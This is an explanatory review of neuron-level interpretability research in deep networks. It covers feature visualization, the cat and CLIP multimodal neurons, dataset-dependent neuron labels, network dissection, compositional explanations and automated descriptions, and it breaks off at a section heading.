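# What Neurons in Deep Networks Represent, How They Interact, What Removing Them Does, and How to Correct a Wrong Prediction

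## The four questions and the background they need

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through many layers of simple numerical units called neurons, by loose analogy with brain cells. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs match a large set of examples. Nobody decides in advance what each neuron should do, and the neurons' roles are a by-product of training. Interpretability research tries to work out those roles afterwards.

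For neurons in particular, the research has mostly pursued four questions:

1. What does a single neuron represent? If one neuron responded only to cats and another only to wheels, a person could read the network's computation part by part.
2. How do neurons interact? Every output depends on many neurons at once, so even a complete catalogue of single neurons might leave the computation unexplained.
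3. What does removing neurons do? A neuron can respond reliably to cats while no later layer makes any use of it, and taking it away is the plainest way to find out.
4. How can someone correct one particular wrong prediction in a trained model? Users notice a model's mistakes before anything else about its workings. Retraining is expensive, and it may spoil predictions that were right.

### What a neuron computes

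A neuron takes in several numbers and puts out one. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a small case. Three neurons in one layer have the outputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. These outputs are their activations. A neuron in the next layer has one weight for each of them, and a weight is a number, fixed by training, that sets how much an input counts and in which direction. Here the weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results:

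(0.34 × 0.2) + (−0.02 × 0.4) + (1.01 × 0.6) = 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666

The neuron then applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, here the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the activation is 0.666. A layer is a set of such neurons that take the same inputs. Another neuron in the same layer has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is −3.018, so its activation is zero. Without the nonlinear step, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

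A gradient is the rate at which one number changes when another changes slightly. If the third input rises from 0.6 to 0.61, the first neuron's activation rises by 0.0101, so its gradient with respect to that input is 1.01. The silent neuron's gradient is zero because a small change in any input leaves the sum far below zero. Training uses the gradients of the network's error with respect to its weights. Many interpretability methods also use gradients, to estimate how a small change in a neuron would affect an output, or how a small change in the image would affect a neuron.

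Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with a value that carries no information about the input, such as zero, and seeing what changes. In the example, the experimenter would replace 0.666 with 0 and run the later layers as usual.

The word "neuron" is less settled in a convolutional network, the usual design for images until a few years ago. Such a network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position, producing a map of numbers. Feucht and Bau count the filter as the neuron, but note that other researchers call the whole map a channel and use "neuron" for its value at one position. Most studies that label or delete neurons use the filter sense, often with "unit" as a synonym, so ablating one neuron in these studies removes its response everywhere in the image.

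Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part (also called an MLP), which processes each token's numbers separately. Researchers measure an MLP neuron's activation after the nonlinearity and before the weights that project the result back into the token's list. The neuron has a separate activation at each token, so saying that it "fired" is incomplete without saying where in the text.

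### Where the questions came from

The questions about representation and interaction go back to back-propagation, the method used to train the networks. In *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described it as a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce the difference between its actual and desired outputs. They claimed that the hidden units, the neurons between the input and the output, come to represent important features of the task, and that interactions among these units capture its regularities. Back-propagation is also the general way to correct a network, since training on more examples of the right answer changes the weights, but it was not designed to fix one mistake without affecting the network's other outputs.

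Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, gave the demonstration that people still cite. He used two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each and twelve relationships such as father, aunt and nephew. According to cybertronai's *Family trees / kinship task*, a later write-up of the experiment, the trained network picked out nationality, generation and branch of the family, although none of these appears explicitly in the input. The network was small enough for a researcher to look at each hidden unit in turn.

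Research on artificial neural networks borrows two methods from neuroscience, recording from cells and damaging them. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) traces how both carried over. An experimenter who records from a cell varies the stimulus and describes the cell by its receptive field, roughly the stimulus that provokes the strongest response. In a famous example from 1959, Hubel and Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex with receptive fields shaped like edges. In a damage experiment, the experimenter silences a cell and observes what the system can no longer do. Silencing exactly one cell is technically difficult in a living brain but easy in an artificial network, where the experimenter can also read every activation on every input.

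The habits came with the assumption that the individual neuron is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) connects the early studies of single neurons to this view, known as the "neuron doctrine". The assumption was already shaky. Hinton had used the word "distributed" in a title in 1986, and according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), researchers have largely abandoned the idea of localized representation in favour of patterns spread over many neurons.

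Networks then became too large to inspect by eye. AlexNet, the image classifier that showed in 2012 what convolutional networks could do, had 8 layers and 60 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights). Several groups built tools to describe single neurons in networks of this kind, and the old questions became more specific as they did.

Chris Olah and colleagues discussed how neurons interact in *Feature Visualization* (2017). Most of the article concerns what single neurons respond to. Some neurons responded to odd mixtures, including one that responded to cats, foxes and cars, and this made Olah and colleagues doubt that the neuron was the right unit of analysis. They instead treated each neuron's activation as a coordinate, so that any combination of activations is a vector in a space with one dimension per neuron, and a single neuron is just one direction among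 many. Adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gave them a black and white mosaic. They acknowledged that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", and that hundreds of directions interact in a real network, while their pictures could show only a few. When Google Research announced *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* in early 2018, it acknowledged that the 2017 work had not shown how the neurons connect to what the network does in practice.

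Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, removed neurons to study why some networks do well on new inputs while others merely memorise their training examples. They suspected that the difference lay in how heavily a network relies on a few neurons. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, give a second reason for a general audience. Researchers had focused on easily interpreted neurons, such as "cat neurons", without checking whether these mattered more than the larger number that are hard to interpret, and deleting both kinds would test this.

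In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied both what units represent and what removing them does. They asked, for example, whether a unit that activates on trees reflects a spurious correlation or has a causal role in how the network handles trees. They matched units to human concepts using a method called network dissection, then forced chosen units to output zero.

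The question about correction came from a different source, the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA presented the programme to prospective contractors in August 2016. The slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), list six questions a user would want to ask a system. Five are about why it acted as it did, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails and when to trust it. The last is "How do I correct an error?" The programme gave this question less weight than the others from the start. One slide gives correcting the system's mistakes as an aim but adds "(perhaps)", and the evaluation plan lists correctability under "Extra Credit". Three years later, Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, wrote that the teams were assessing user understanding,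 trust and task performance.

Correction is still the least developed of the four. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, argues that when a language model states a falsehood or shows a bias, developers have few ways to fix it besides retraining or further tuning on human feedback. In *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, Belinkov dates the first interpretability papers back at least 40 years, but still argues for results that people can act on.

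No early text seems to pose all four questions together. Rumelhart and colleagues asked about representation and interaction, Bau and colleagues asked about representation and removal, and DARPA's list concerns whole systems and doesn't mention neurons. The closest is a 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, which covers the roles of components, how components interact, interventions that delete or replace activations, and the editing of a model's parameters. But it groups these topics in retrospect, after work on them had developed separately. That separate development helps explain why a method that answers one of the questions well may help little with another.

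### Three kinds of evidence

A claim about a neuron can rest on what its activation correlates with, what it causes, or whether knowing about it lets someone repair the model. Researchers have not always distinguished these kinds of evidence. Sharkey and colleagues regret that the field has often presented hypotheses about a component's role as conclusions.

Correlational evidence comes from observing a network's activations. A researcher collects the inputs that most activate a neuron and looks for what they share, or trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts some concept from the activations. If a probe can tell German text from other text, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) illustrates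 why this matters with a model that refuses a request. The cause may be an internal representation of toxicity, or it may be a superficial correlate such as the mention of a particular demographic group. The two could look much the same in ordinary data, but a model that relies on the correlate is much less likely to behave well on unfamiliar requests.

Causal evidence requires an intervention. Researchers can change the input to learn what makes a neuron fire, or change the neuron itself to learn how its firing affects the network. What makes a neuron fire may not predict what its firing does. Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's class selectivity, which measures how much more strongly it responds to its preferred class than to the rest, poorly predicted how much removing the unit harmed the network's performance.

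Sometimes they do match. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports on a transformer that fills in Sudoku-style boards, where certain neurons seem to make the model settle on a digit when a cell allows only one. The experimenters took 1,000 boards with two such cells and replaced the activations of the neurons for one cell with their averages. The logit of the correct digit in that cell (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) fell by 11.4, while the logit for the other cell rose by 0.66. The second figure makes the result persuasive, because general damage to the model would probably have lowered both logits.

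Neurons can have a large causal effect on a model's answer without that effect showing what they represent. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests language models on questions that take two steps. In one, the model has to get from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to the answer, Scar. The experimenters recorded 12 neurons while the model answered the simple question about the main character, then copied those activations into its run on the two-step question. This flipped the answer in 10 of 11 cases in each of two small language models and in 8 of 10 in a third. Copying 12 random neurons never did. The paper does not conclude that the chosen neurons encode only "Simba", because part of the effect was a disruption of the right answer that did not depend on copying in the matching character.

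A neuron's causal role can also change with the state of other neurons. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes neurons in a language model that look like truth detectors but are dormant or work against the model's true-or-false verdict when the model is intact. They begin to support the verdict once a different neuron is ablated, so testing them only in the intact model would miss this role.

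For the same reason, removing neurons one at a time cannot show how they interact. If two neurons carry the same signal and either is enough, removing one changes nothing, but removing both destroys the behaviour. There are also too many combinations to test them all. The last convolutional layer in the classifier that Bau and colleagues studied has 512 units, which form 130,816 pairs and roughly 10^154 possible groups. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) classes finding groups of neurons by ablation as NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general.

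Practical evidence is a repair that works. Sharkey and colleagues count such repairs among the ways to validate an explanation. Researchers change the model as the explanation suggests and check that its behaviour changes as predicted. But people can repair a network without understanding it. They have used back-propagation to reduce errors since 1986 without learning from it what the hidden units represent. A successful repair therefore supports an explanation only to the extent that the explanation was needed to make it. For this reason, Sharkey and colleagues also ask for fair comparisons with other methods on tasks that haven't been cherry-picked. They judged that interpretability tools had not proved consistently useful in such comparisons.

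Finding the neuron that caused an error does not always show how to correct it. Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds mostly to the texture of dog fur but also activates on a spoon of similar colour and texture. Suppose a classifier called that spoon a dog, and ablation showed that this neuron was the reason. Silencing the neuron would correct the error, but it would probably also make the classifier miss some real dogs. Permanently editing the neuron's weights would have the same problem.

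## Finding the inputs that drive a neuron

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues found the spoon by looking at the photographs that most activated the dog-fur neuron. They also used gradients to create images from scratch that activated it. Most descriptions of single neurons, including the best-known claims about neurons that detect cats or celebrities, start from one of these two procedures.

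### Searching a dataset

The simpler procedure has three steps:

1. Run every input in a dataset through the trained network and record the neuron's activation on each. For a convolutional filter, the experimenter first reduces the map of activations to one number, such as its average.
2. Sort the inputs by activation and keep the highest, often about ten.
3. Look for what these inputs have in common, and take that as a first guess at what the neuron represents.

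Collecting the dataset examples that most activate a neuron needs no gradients, and every example is a realistic input. But *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) describes two difficulties. There is no rule for how many examples to keep or how to combine them. Also, only part of each input may cause the activation, and that part is hard to identify by inspection. If the top ten photographs all show a dog on a lawn, the neuron may respond to the dog, the grass or both.

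### Creating an input

Erhan and colleagues pointed out that there was no need to restrict the search to images that already exist. They proposed looking for the best possible input, a method they called activation maximization:

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here x is an image treated as a list of pixel values, and h(x) is the neuron's weighted sum on that image, before the nonlinear function. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is a fixed number. So x* is the image that gives the largest h among all images with norm ρ.

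The earlier neuron, with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, shows why the norm of the inputs has to be fixed. Its inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 gave a sum of 0.666. Doubling every input would double the sum, so without a limit there is no maximum. Those three inputs have a norm of 0.748. The best inputs with that norm are about 0.239, −0.014 and 0.709, which give 0.798. They are the weights scaled down, so the second input is almost zero because its weight is. For any neuron in a network's first layer, the best input is likewise a scaled copy of the filter.

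Deeper neurons have no such formula, so Erhan and colleagues used gradient ascent:

1. Start from an image of random pixels, each between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of h with respect to every pixel.
3. Move all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises h.
4. Rescale the image so that its norm equals the average norm of the images in the dataset.
5. Repeat from step 2 until h hardly increases.

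The network's weights stay fixed throughout, and only the image changes.

They tried this on networks with three hidden layers. They trained some on 2.5 million handwritten digits and others on 100,000 12×12-pixel patches of natural images. Gradient ascent can stop at a local peak that is lower than the highest one, so they ran it from nine random starting images for each unit. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. Some third-layer patterns looked like distorted digits, and some units trained on natural images seemed to detect corners. When they tested each unit's pattern on the other units, it mostly activated only the unit it was made for.

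On 20-by-20-pixel patches, the searches no longer converged on one pattern. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked on their first datasets because those were so simple. The approach remained in use, and a survey ten years later, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), still formulates the problem as they did.

### The cat neuron

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) used both procedures in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, the study that made "cat neurons" famous. They tested whether a network could develop a face detector without being told which images contained faces. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a network with a billion connections to reconstruct the frames from a compressed description. Training took three days on 1,000 machines.

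They then looked for a face neuron. The test set had 37,000 images, of which 13,026 were faces and the rest were other objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each neuron, they tried 20 thresholds between its lowest and highest activation, counted an image as a face if the activation was above the threshold, and kept the best accuracy. They did the same for cat faces and human bodies. The table gives the accuracy of the best neuron and of three baselines. The linear filter scores each test image by its similarity to a patch cut from a training image, and the table gives the accuracy of the best of 100,000 patches.

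| Target | Always answering "no" | Best neuron before training | Best linear filter | Best neuron after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.8% | 67.0% | 74.0% | 81.7% |
| Human bodies | 64.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 76.8% |
| Cat faces | 64.8% | 66.0% | 67.8% | 74.6% |

The cat neuron was therefore wrong on about a quarter of its test images. This somewhat understates its error rate, because Le and colleagues chose both the neuron and its threshold using the same images on which they reported its accuracy. They chose the baselines in a similar way, though, so this bias is less likely to explain the gap of about seven points between the cat neuron and the best filter. A control experiment on faces also supports their account. When they removed the training images in which a standard face detector found a face, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%, about the same as a filter's.

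To see what the neurons responded to, they collected the 48 test images that activated each neuron most and ran activation maximization with the input norm fixed at 1. Because the pictures looked right, they took the results as confirmation that the network had learned the concepts of faces, cat faces and bodies. But 48 images are about 0.1% of the face test set, and a neuron whose top 48 images are all faces can still make many mistakes on the rest. The accuracy figures are better evidence of what these neurons detect, and by that measure they are weak detectors.

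### Why unconstrained images turn to noise

Gradient ascent on a large image classifier usually produces something that looks like static if the picture is not constrained. *Feature Visualization* describes the results as full of high-frequency patterns (sharp changes from one pixel to the next) that the network responds to strongly.

A colour image 200 pixels square has 120,000 adjustable values. Each optimization step changes all of them in whatever way raises the activation, whether or not the changes could occur together in a photograph. Thousands of tiny changes can add up to a strong response without forming a recognizable object. Fixing the norm doesn't prevent this, because it limits only the overall size of the pixel values, not their arrangement. The problem seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier fail. The network's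 design also contributes, because many convolutional networks skip positions or merge neighbouring ones between layers, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Olah and colleagues said they did not fully understand the effect.

The remedy is to restrict the search to images that are more like natural ones. They sort the ways of doing this into three families:

- Frequency penalties punish differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step. They remove noise, but they also discourage genuine edges.
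- Transformation robustness means shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly at random before each step. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions stops working when the image moves, while an ear or a wheel still activates the neuron.
- Learned priors come from a second model trained on real images. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* used an image generator in this way and obtained pictures that look almost real. The drawback is that a viewer cannot tell which details come from the neuron and which from the generator.

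*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several constraints because earlier optimized images were hard to recognize. Olah and colleagues later combined random transformations with a different way of representing the image. They adjusted the strengths of wave patterns of different widths rather than adjusting pixels directly, scaled the patterns so that fine detail had no advantage, and removed the usual correlations between colours. At each of 2,560 steps, they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. They could not say whether the new representation only speeds up the search or also leads to different images.

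Every constraint makes the picture easier to read by excluding images that the neuron would respond to, so the result reflects the experimenter's choices as well as the neuron.

A single picture can also mislead by being incomplete. For the dog-fur neuron, the basic search gave an image with eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then optimized several images at once, adding a term to the objective to reward differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur texture was the better description, and the photographs broadly supported this. However, rewarding differences can itself introduce unrelated details, including eyes.

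### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied both procedures to CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with their captions. In the half of CLIP that processes images, they found neurons that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. A Spider-Man neuron responds to people in the costume, to comic-book drawings, to spiders and to a picture of the word "spider". For comparison, they showed a person-detecting neuron in Inception V1, the older classifier used in *Feature Visualization*. It responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them or to text.

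For each neuron, the researchers looked at optimized images, the photographs that activated it most, and the English words that activated it most when rendered as pictures. They judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons to be interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). Another 18% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things, and the researchers could make no sense of the other 6%. These figures reflect the researchers' own impressions, and a neuron could count as interpretable even if nobody tested whether its description predicted its activations.

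Goh and colleagues tested a few neurons much more thoroughly. For one that seemed to represent Donald Trump, they collected about 650 images with activations ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive, and a person sorted the images into categories without seeing the activations. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. At lower levels, the neuron also responded to associates such as Mike Pence. The researchers acknowledge that this method shows what is in an image when the neuron fires at a given strength, but not how often the neuron fails to fire when Trump is in the image.

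A neuron for East Africa activated most strongly for flags, country names and other national symbols. Its medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to depend mostly on the ethnicity of the people in the picture. Someone who looked only at the top ten images would have called it a neuron for national symbols and missed its response to ethnicity, which has obvious implications for bias.

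Because the neurons respond to writing, adding text to an image can fool the model. A neuron that responded to piggy banks also responded to dollar signs, and one for waste containers responded to the word "trash". The experimenters wrote such text eight times across each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing about 7% to 8% of the pixels. Adding "trash" changed the model's classification to "waste container" in 95.4% of cases, "meow" changed it to "Siamese cat" in 46.5%, and three dollar signs changed it to "piggy bank" in 36.4%.

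This is stronger evidence than a gallery of pictures, because the neurons' responses led to a prediction about the model's errors that could have proved wrong. But it doesn't isolate the neurons, since text on a photograph changes many activations at once. The experimenters also found effective words by trying short class names, without looking at neurons. "Shark" came from that search and worked in 62.2% of cases. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) comes closer to isolating the neurons. It reports multimodal neurons inside a language model connected to images, and finds that changing their activations can remove concepts from the model's captions.

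Describing neurons one by one also misses some of the information in a network. *Multimodal neurons*, a companion post from OpenAI, reports that CLIP could often recognize photographs taken in San Francisco, sometimes identifying the neighbourhood. The researchers looked for a San Francisco neuron but did not find one. They believed the information was there in some other form, such as a direction across many neurons.

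### The same neuron on different datasets

A neuron's top examples also depend on the dataset, sometimes heavily. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest case. BERT, a language model from 2018, summarizes a sentence as a list of 768 numbers. The paper treats each number as a neuron, although none is an MLP neuron.

Among questions from Quora, the ones that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones were about historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they were about characters taking things out of bags and pockets. A researcher who looked at only one of these sources would have labeled the neuron confidently, but the label would have been different for each source.

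The experimenters then checked how common this was, using 624,712 sentences from four datasets. Annotators saw ten sentences at a time and recorded any pattern. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top examples or a random selection. Two annotators judged each set, and the figures count the sets in which both found a pattern:

- For 25 randomly chosen neurons, 80% of the sets of top sentences had a pattern.
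- For 33 random directions, meaning random mixtures of the 768 numbers, the figure was 82%.
- For 29 random selections of sentences, it was 14%.

The patterns were real in the sense that people did not see them in just any ten sentences. But individual neurons did no better than random mixtures of neurons, and each neuron averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in one dataset may be unrelated to those in another. Within a region, sentences on similar topics lie close together, so the ten most extreme sentences tend to share a topic even if the neuron doesn't encode it. Some annotators also see patterns more readily than others, with one finding an average of 1.6 patterns per set and another 0.56.

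They leave open the possibility that BERT has meaningful directions. They paired every neuron with each of 915 common word pieces, divided the sentences into five bands by the neuron's activation, and checked whether the word piece became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. This held in all four datasets for about 1.9% of the pairs. By chance, it would hold for about 1.7% of pairs in a single dataset, and for far fewer in all four.

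I would be careful about applying the comparison with random directions to other models. In image networks, Olah and colleagues and Goh and colleagues found individual neurons easier to interpret than random directions. BERT's summary numbers may differ because no nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, so there is less reason for concepts to line up with single numbers. The warning about datasets applies much more widely, and repeating the search on a second dataset takes little extra work.

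### Whether the pictures help people predict activations

If a picture explains a neuron, someone who has seen it should be able to predict which new images will activate the neuron. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on Inception V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images that activated one filter strongly and others that activated it very little. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the filter more. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method.

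The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than chance. A second experiment, with 23 participants, replicated the advantage of photographs and found no significant difference between experts and lay people. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, as in many publications, accuracy fell to 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph.

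Borowski and colleagues found that participants did only slightly better on hand-picked filters than on random ones, and the difference was not significant. This did not support the common suspicion that researchers had published only their most readable filters. The test was deliberately easy, though, because one of the two new photographs came from the filter's strongest activations and the other from its weakest. Telling a strong activation from a medium one would be harder, so 82% and 92% are close to upper limits.

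*Feature Visualization* argued in 2017 that synthetic images separate what causes an activation from what merely tends to accompany it. The human tests came later and do not really refute this argument. Suppose that a filter responds to fur, and that most furry things in the dataset are dogs. A participant who sees a row of dog photographs will correctly pick the new photograph with a dog in it, while believing that the filter detects dogs. Because the reference photographs and the new ones come from the same collection, this mistake doesn't lower the participant's score, but it would lead to wrong predictions for a furry coat or a spoon that looks like fur.

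Goh and colleagues used optimized synthetic images to conclude that a neuron that responded to cats, foxes and cars was detecting two unrelated things, rather than something they share, such as a resemblance between eyes and headlights. The images showed a complete cat head with whiskers and, separately, the chrome and corners of a car body.

This reasoning assumes that a synthetic image activates the neuron for the same reasons as a photograph. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos et al., 2023) shows that these synthetic images can be manipulated. Gradient ascent passes through images unlike any photograph, so a network that processes them differently from photographs could produce an image unrelated to its ordinary behaviour. An auditor who suspects that a neuron responds to fur would do better to change only the fur in real photographs and measure the activation again.

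## Naming a neuron's concept and testing the name

One layer of a large network can have thousands of neurons, too many for people to describe by studying pictures, so researchers have built programs that give every neuron in a layer a name or short description. A name is also easier to test than a gallery of pictures because we can use it to predict how the neuron will respond to new images. If a neuron detects airplanes, it should be active where there are airplanes and inactive elsewhere.

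### Network dissection

Bau and colleagues applied network dissection to VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The method needs to know which parts of each image show which concept. For this they used a segmentation model, a second network that marks every position in an image where it finds, say, a tree. They then treated each unit as follows:

1. Run a set of held-out images through the network, and enlarge the unit's map of activations to the size of the image.
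2. Find the threshold that only 1% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image. The positions above it form the unit's active region.
3. Compare the active region with the region that the segmentation model marks for each of 1,825 concepts, which include objects, parts of objects, materials and colours.
4. Score each comparison, and name the unit after the concept with the highest score.

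The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (positions in both regions) / (positions in at least one region)

Suppose an image has 100 positions. The unit is active at 10 of them, the segmentation model marks 30 as airplane, and 8 positions are in both regions. The union has 10 + 30 − 8 = 32 positions, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 8/32, or 0.25. The real calculation sums the intersections and the unions over all the images before dividing.

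At an IoU of 4% or more, the 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The units two layers earlier matched only 28 kinds of object but slightly more parts. The network learned only from scene labels such as "hangar" and "runway", with no object labels, yet unit 150 in the last convolutional layer became an airplane detector.

Bau and colleagues also dissected a network that generates pictures of kitchens. In the layer with the most matches, 41 units matched parts of objects and only 19 matched whole objects. A match in a generator cannot mean that the unit detects something in the picture, because the unit is active before the picture exists. One unit's activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the finished picture would contain a large window, although the generator sometimes drew windows without activating that unit.

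### What an overlap of 9% means

Unit 150 had an IoU of only 9.0% with airplanes. Bau and colleagues then tested it on ImageNet, whose images the network had not seen in training. They classified an image as containing an airplane if the unit's highest activation in it was above 23.4. The balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on airplane images and the accuracy on all other images, was 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

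The two figures differ so much partly because a unit can detect an airplane without being active over all of it. In the example with 100 positions, 8 of the unit's 10 active positions were on the airplane, which is plenty to detect it. The IoU was only 0.25, mostly because the unit was inactive at the other 22 airplane positions. A unit that responded only to tail fins might detect nearly every airplane and have an even lower IoU.

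The fixed 1% threshold also limits the score for rare concepts. Five of the 365 scene classes concern aviation. If all classes were equally common, every aviation image had an airplane filling a tenth of the picture, and no other image had one, airplanes would cover about 0.14% of all positions. The unit's active region covers 1% by definition, so even a unit that was active everywhere on every airplane would have an IoU of about 14%. IoU is therefore more useful for choosing between names for one unit than for judging how well the unit detects its concept. It is also hard to compare a score for airplanes with a score for sky.

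The 85.6% is also easy to misread, because only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes. Unit 150 clearly responds more to airplanes than to most things. But if it was right on 85.6% of both airplane and non-airplane images, and every class had the same number of images, only about 1.2% of the images above the threshold would show an airplane. Bau and colleagues also removed such units to test whether the network uses them to recognize scenes.

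### Combining concepts

Network dissection can give a unit only one name from its list. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, instead searched for a logical formula to describe each unit. They studied the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, another scene classifier, using 1,105 concepts and the top 0.5% of each unit's activations. Their program starts with the concepts with the highest IoU for a unit. It joins each one to further concepts with AND, OR and NOT, keeps the ten best formulas, and repeats until they reach a set length.

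Ordinary dissection labeled unit 106 a bullring detector, with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula raised the IoU to 0.17. The formula included pitches, tennis courts, volleyball courts and baseball fields, so "sports field" was a much better name than "bullring", although the formula excluded football fields.

The mean IoU over the whole layer rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. Some of that rise is automatic, because a longer formula has more freedom to fit whatever the unit does. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) warn in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that longer formulas can artificially inflate the score. When they ran a similar search on untrained networks, it still returned labels, typically unions of colours such as "black OR blue OR grey", so a label alone is not evidence that a unit has learned anything.

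Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and their formulas by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and that 31% were polysemantic. In about a third of the meaningful cases, the words in the formula seemed unrelated although the images had something in common. One formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails. The list of concepts did not include vertical rails, so a person had to work out the name.

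Mu and Andreas ran the same search on a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, using words and parts of speech as the concepts. Several neurons followed crude rules. One fired when the word "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second, and it pushed the model towards answering that the sentences contradict each other. The image classifier tended to be more accurate when well-explained neurons were active (a correlation of 0.31 between IoU and accuracy), while the language model tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.60). They suggest that if a short formula about words can capture a neuron, the neuron is probably relying on a shortcut.

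### Descriptions in sentences

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, a method that writes a phrase for each neuron without using a list of concepts. One example is a neuron that is active on patches of grass only when animals are nearby.

MILAN represents a neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked. To learn how people describe such sets, the researchers showed the top images of about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models to three people each, which gave them 60,000 descriptions. They used these to train two models. The first is a captioning model that estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would use description d for a set of images E. The second estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use d for any neuron at all. MILAN takes 50 likely captions and picks the one with the highest value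 of

log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d)

The second term penalizes descriptions that suit almost anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would call a set of images "animals" with probability 0.04 and "grass near animals" with probability 0.03. A plain captioning model would choose "animals". But if people use "animals" for 2% of all neurons and "grass near animals" for 0.01%, the scores (using natural logarithms) are −2.44 and −1.66, so MILAN chooses the more specific phrase.

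The researchers trained MILAN without one of the networks, used it to describe that network's neurons, and compared the results with the human descriptions using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Across four networks, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, network dissection between 0.21 and 0.25, and the logical formulas at most 0.03. On unfamiliar concepts, MILAN sometimes described brass instruments as noodle dishes or used generic phrases such as "similar color patterns". According to *CoSy* (2024), MILAN's need for a special human-annotated dataset limits its use for other tasks.

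This comparison is also a weak test of whether MILAN's descriptions capture what a neuron does. The people who wrote the reference descriptions saw only the 15 images that activated the neuron most, so MILAN's descriptions could match theirs perfectly and still miss everything the neuron does at lower activations. The paper calls the experiment mainly a sanity check, not direct evidence that the tool is reliable.

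### Explanations written and scored by a language model

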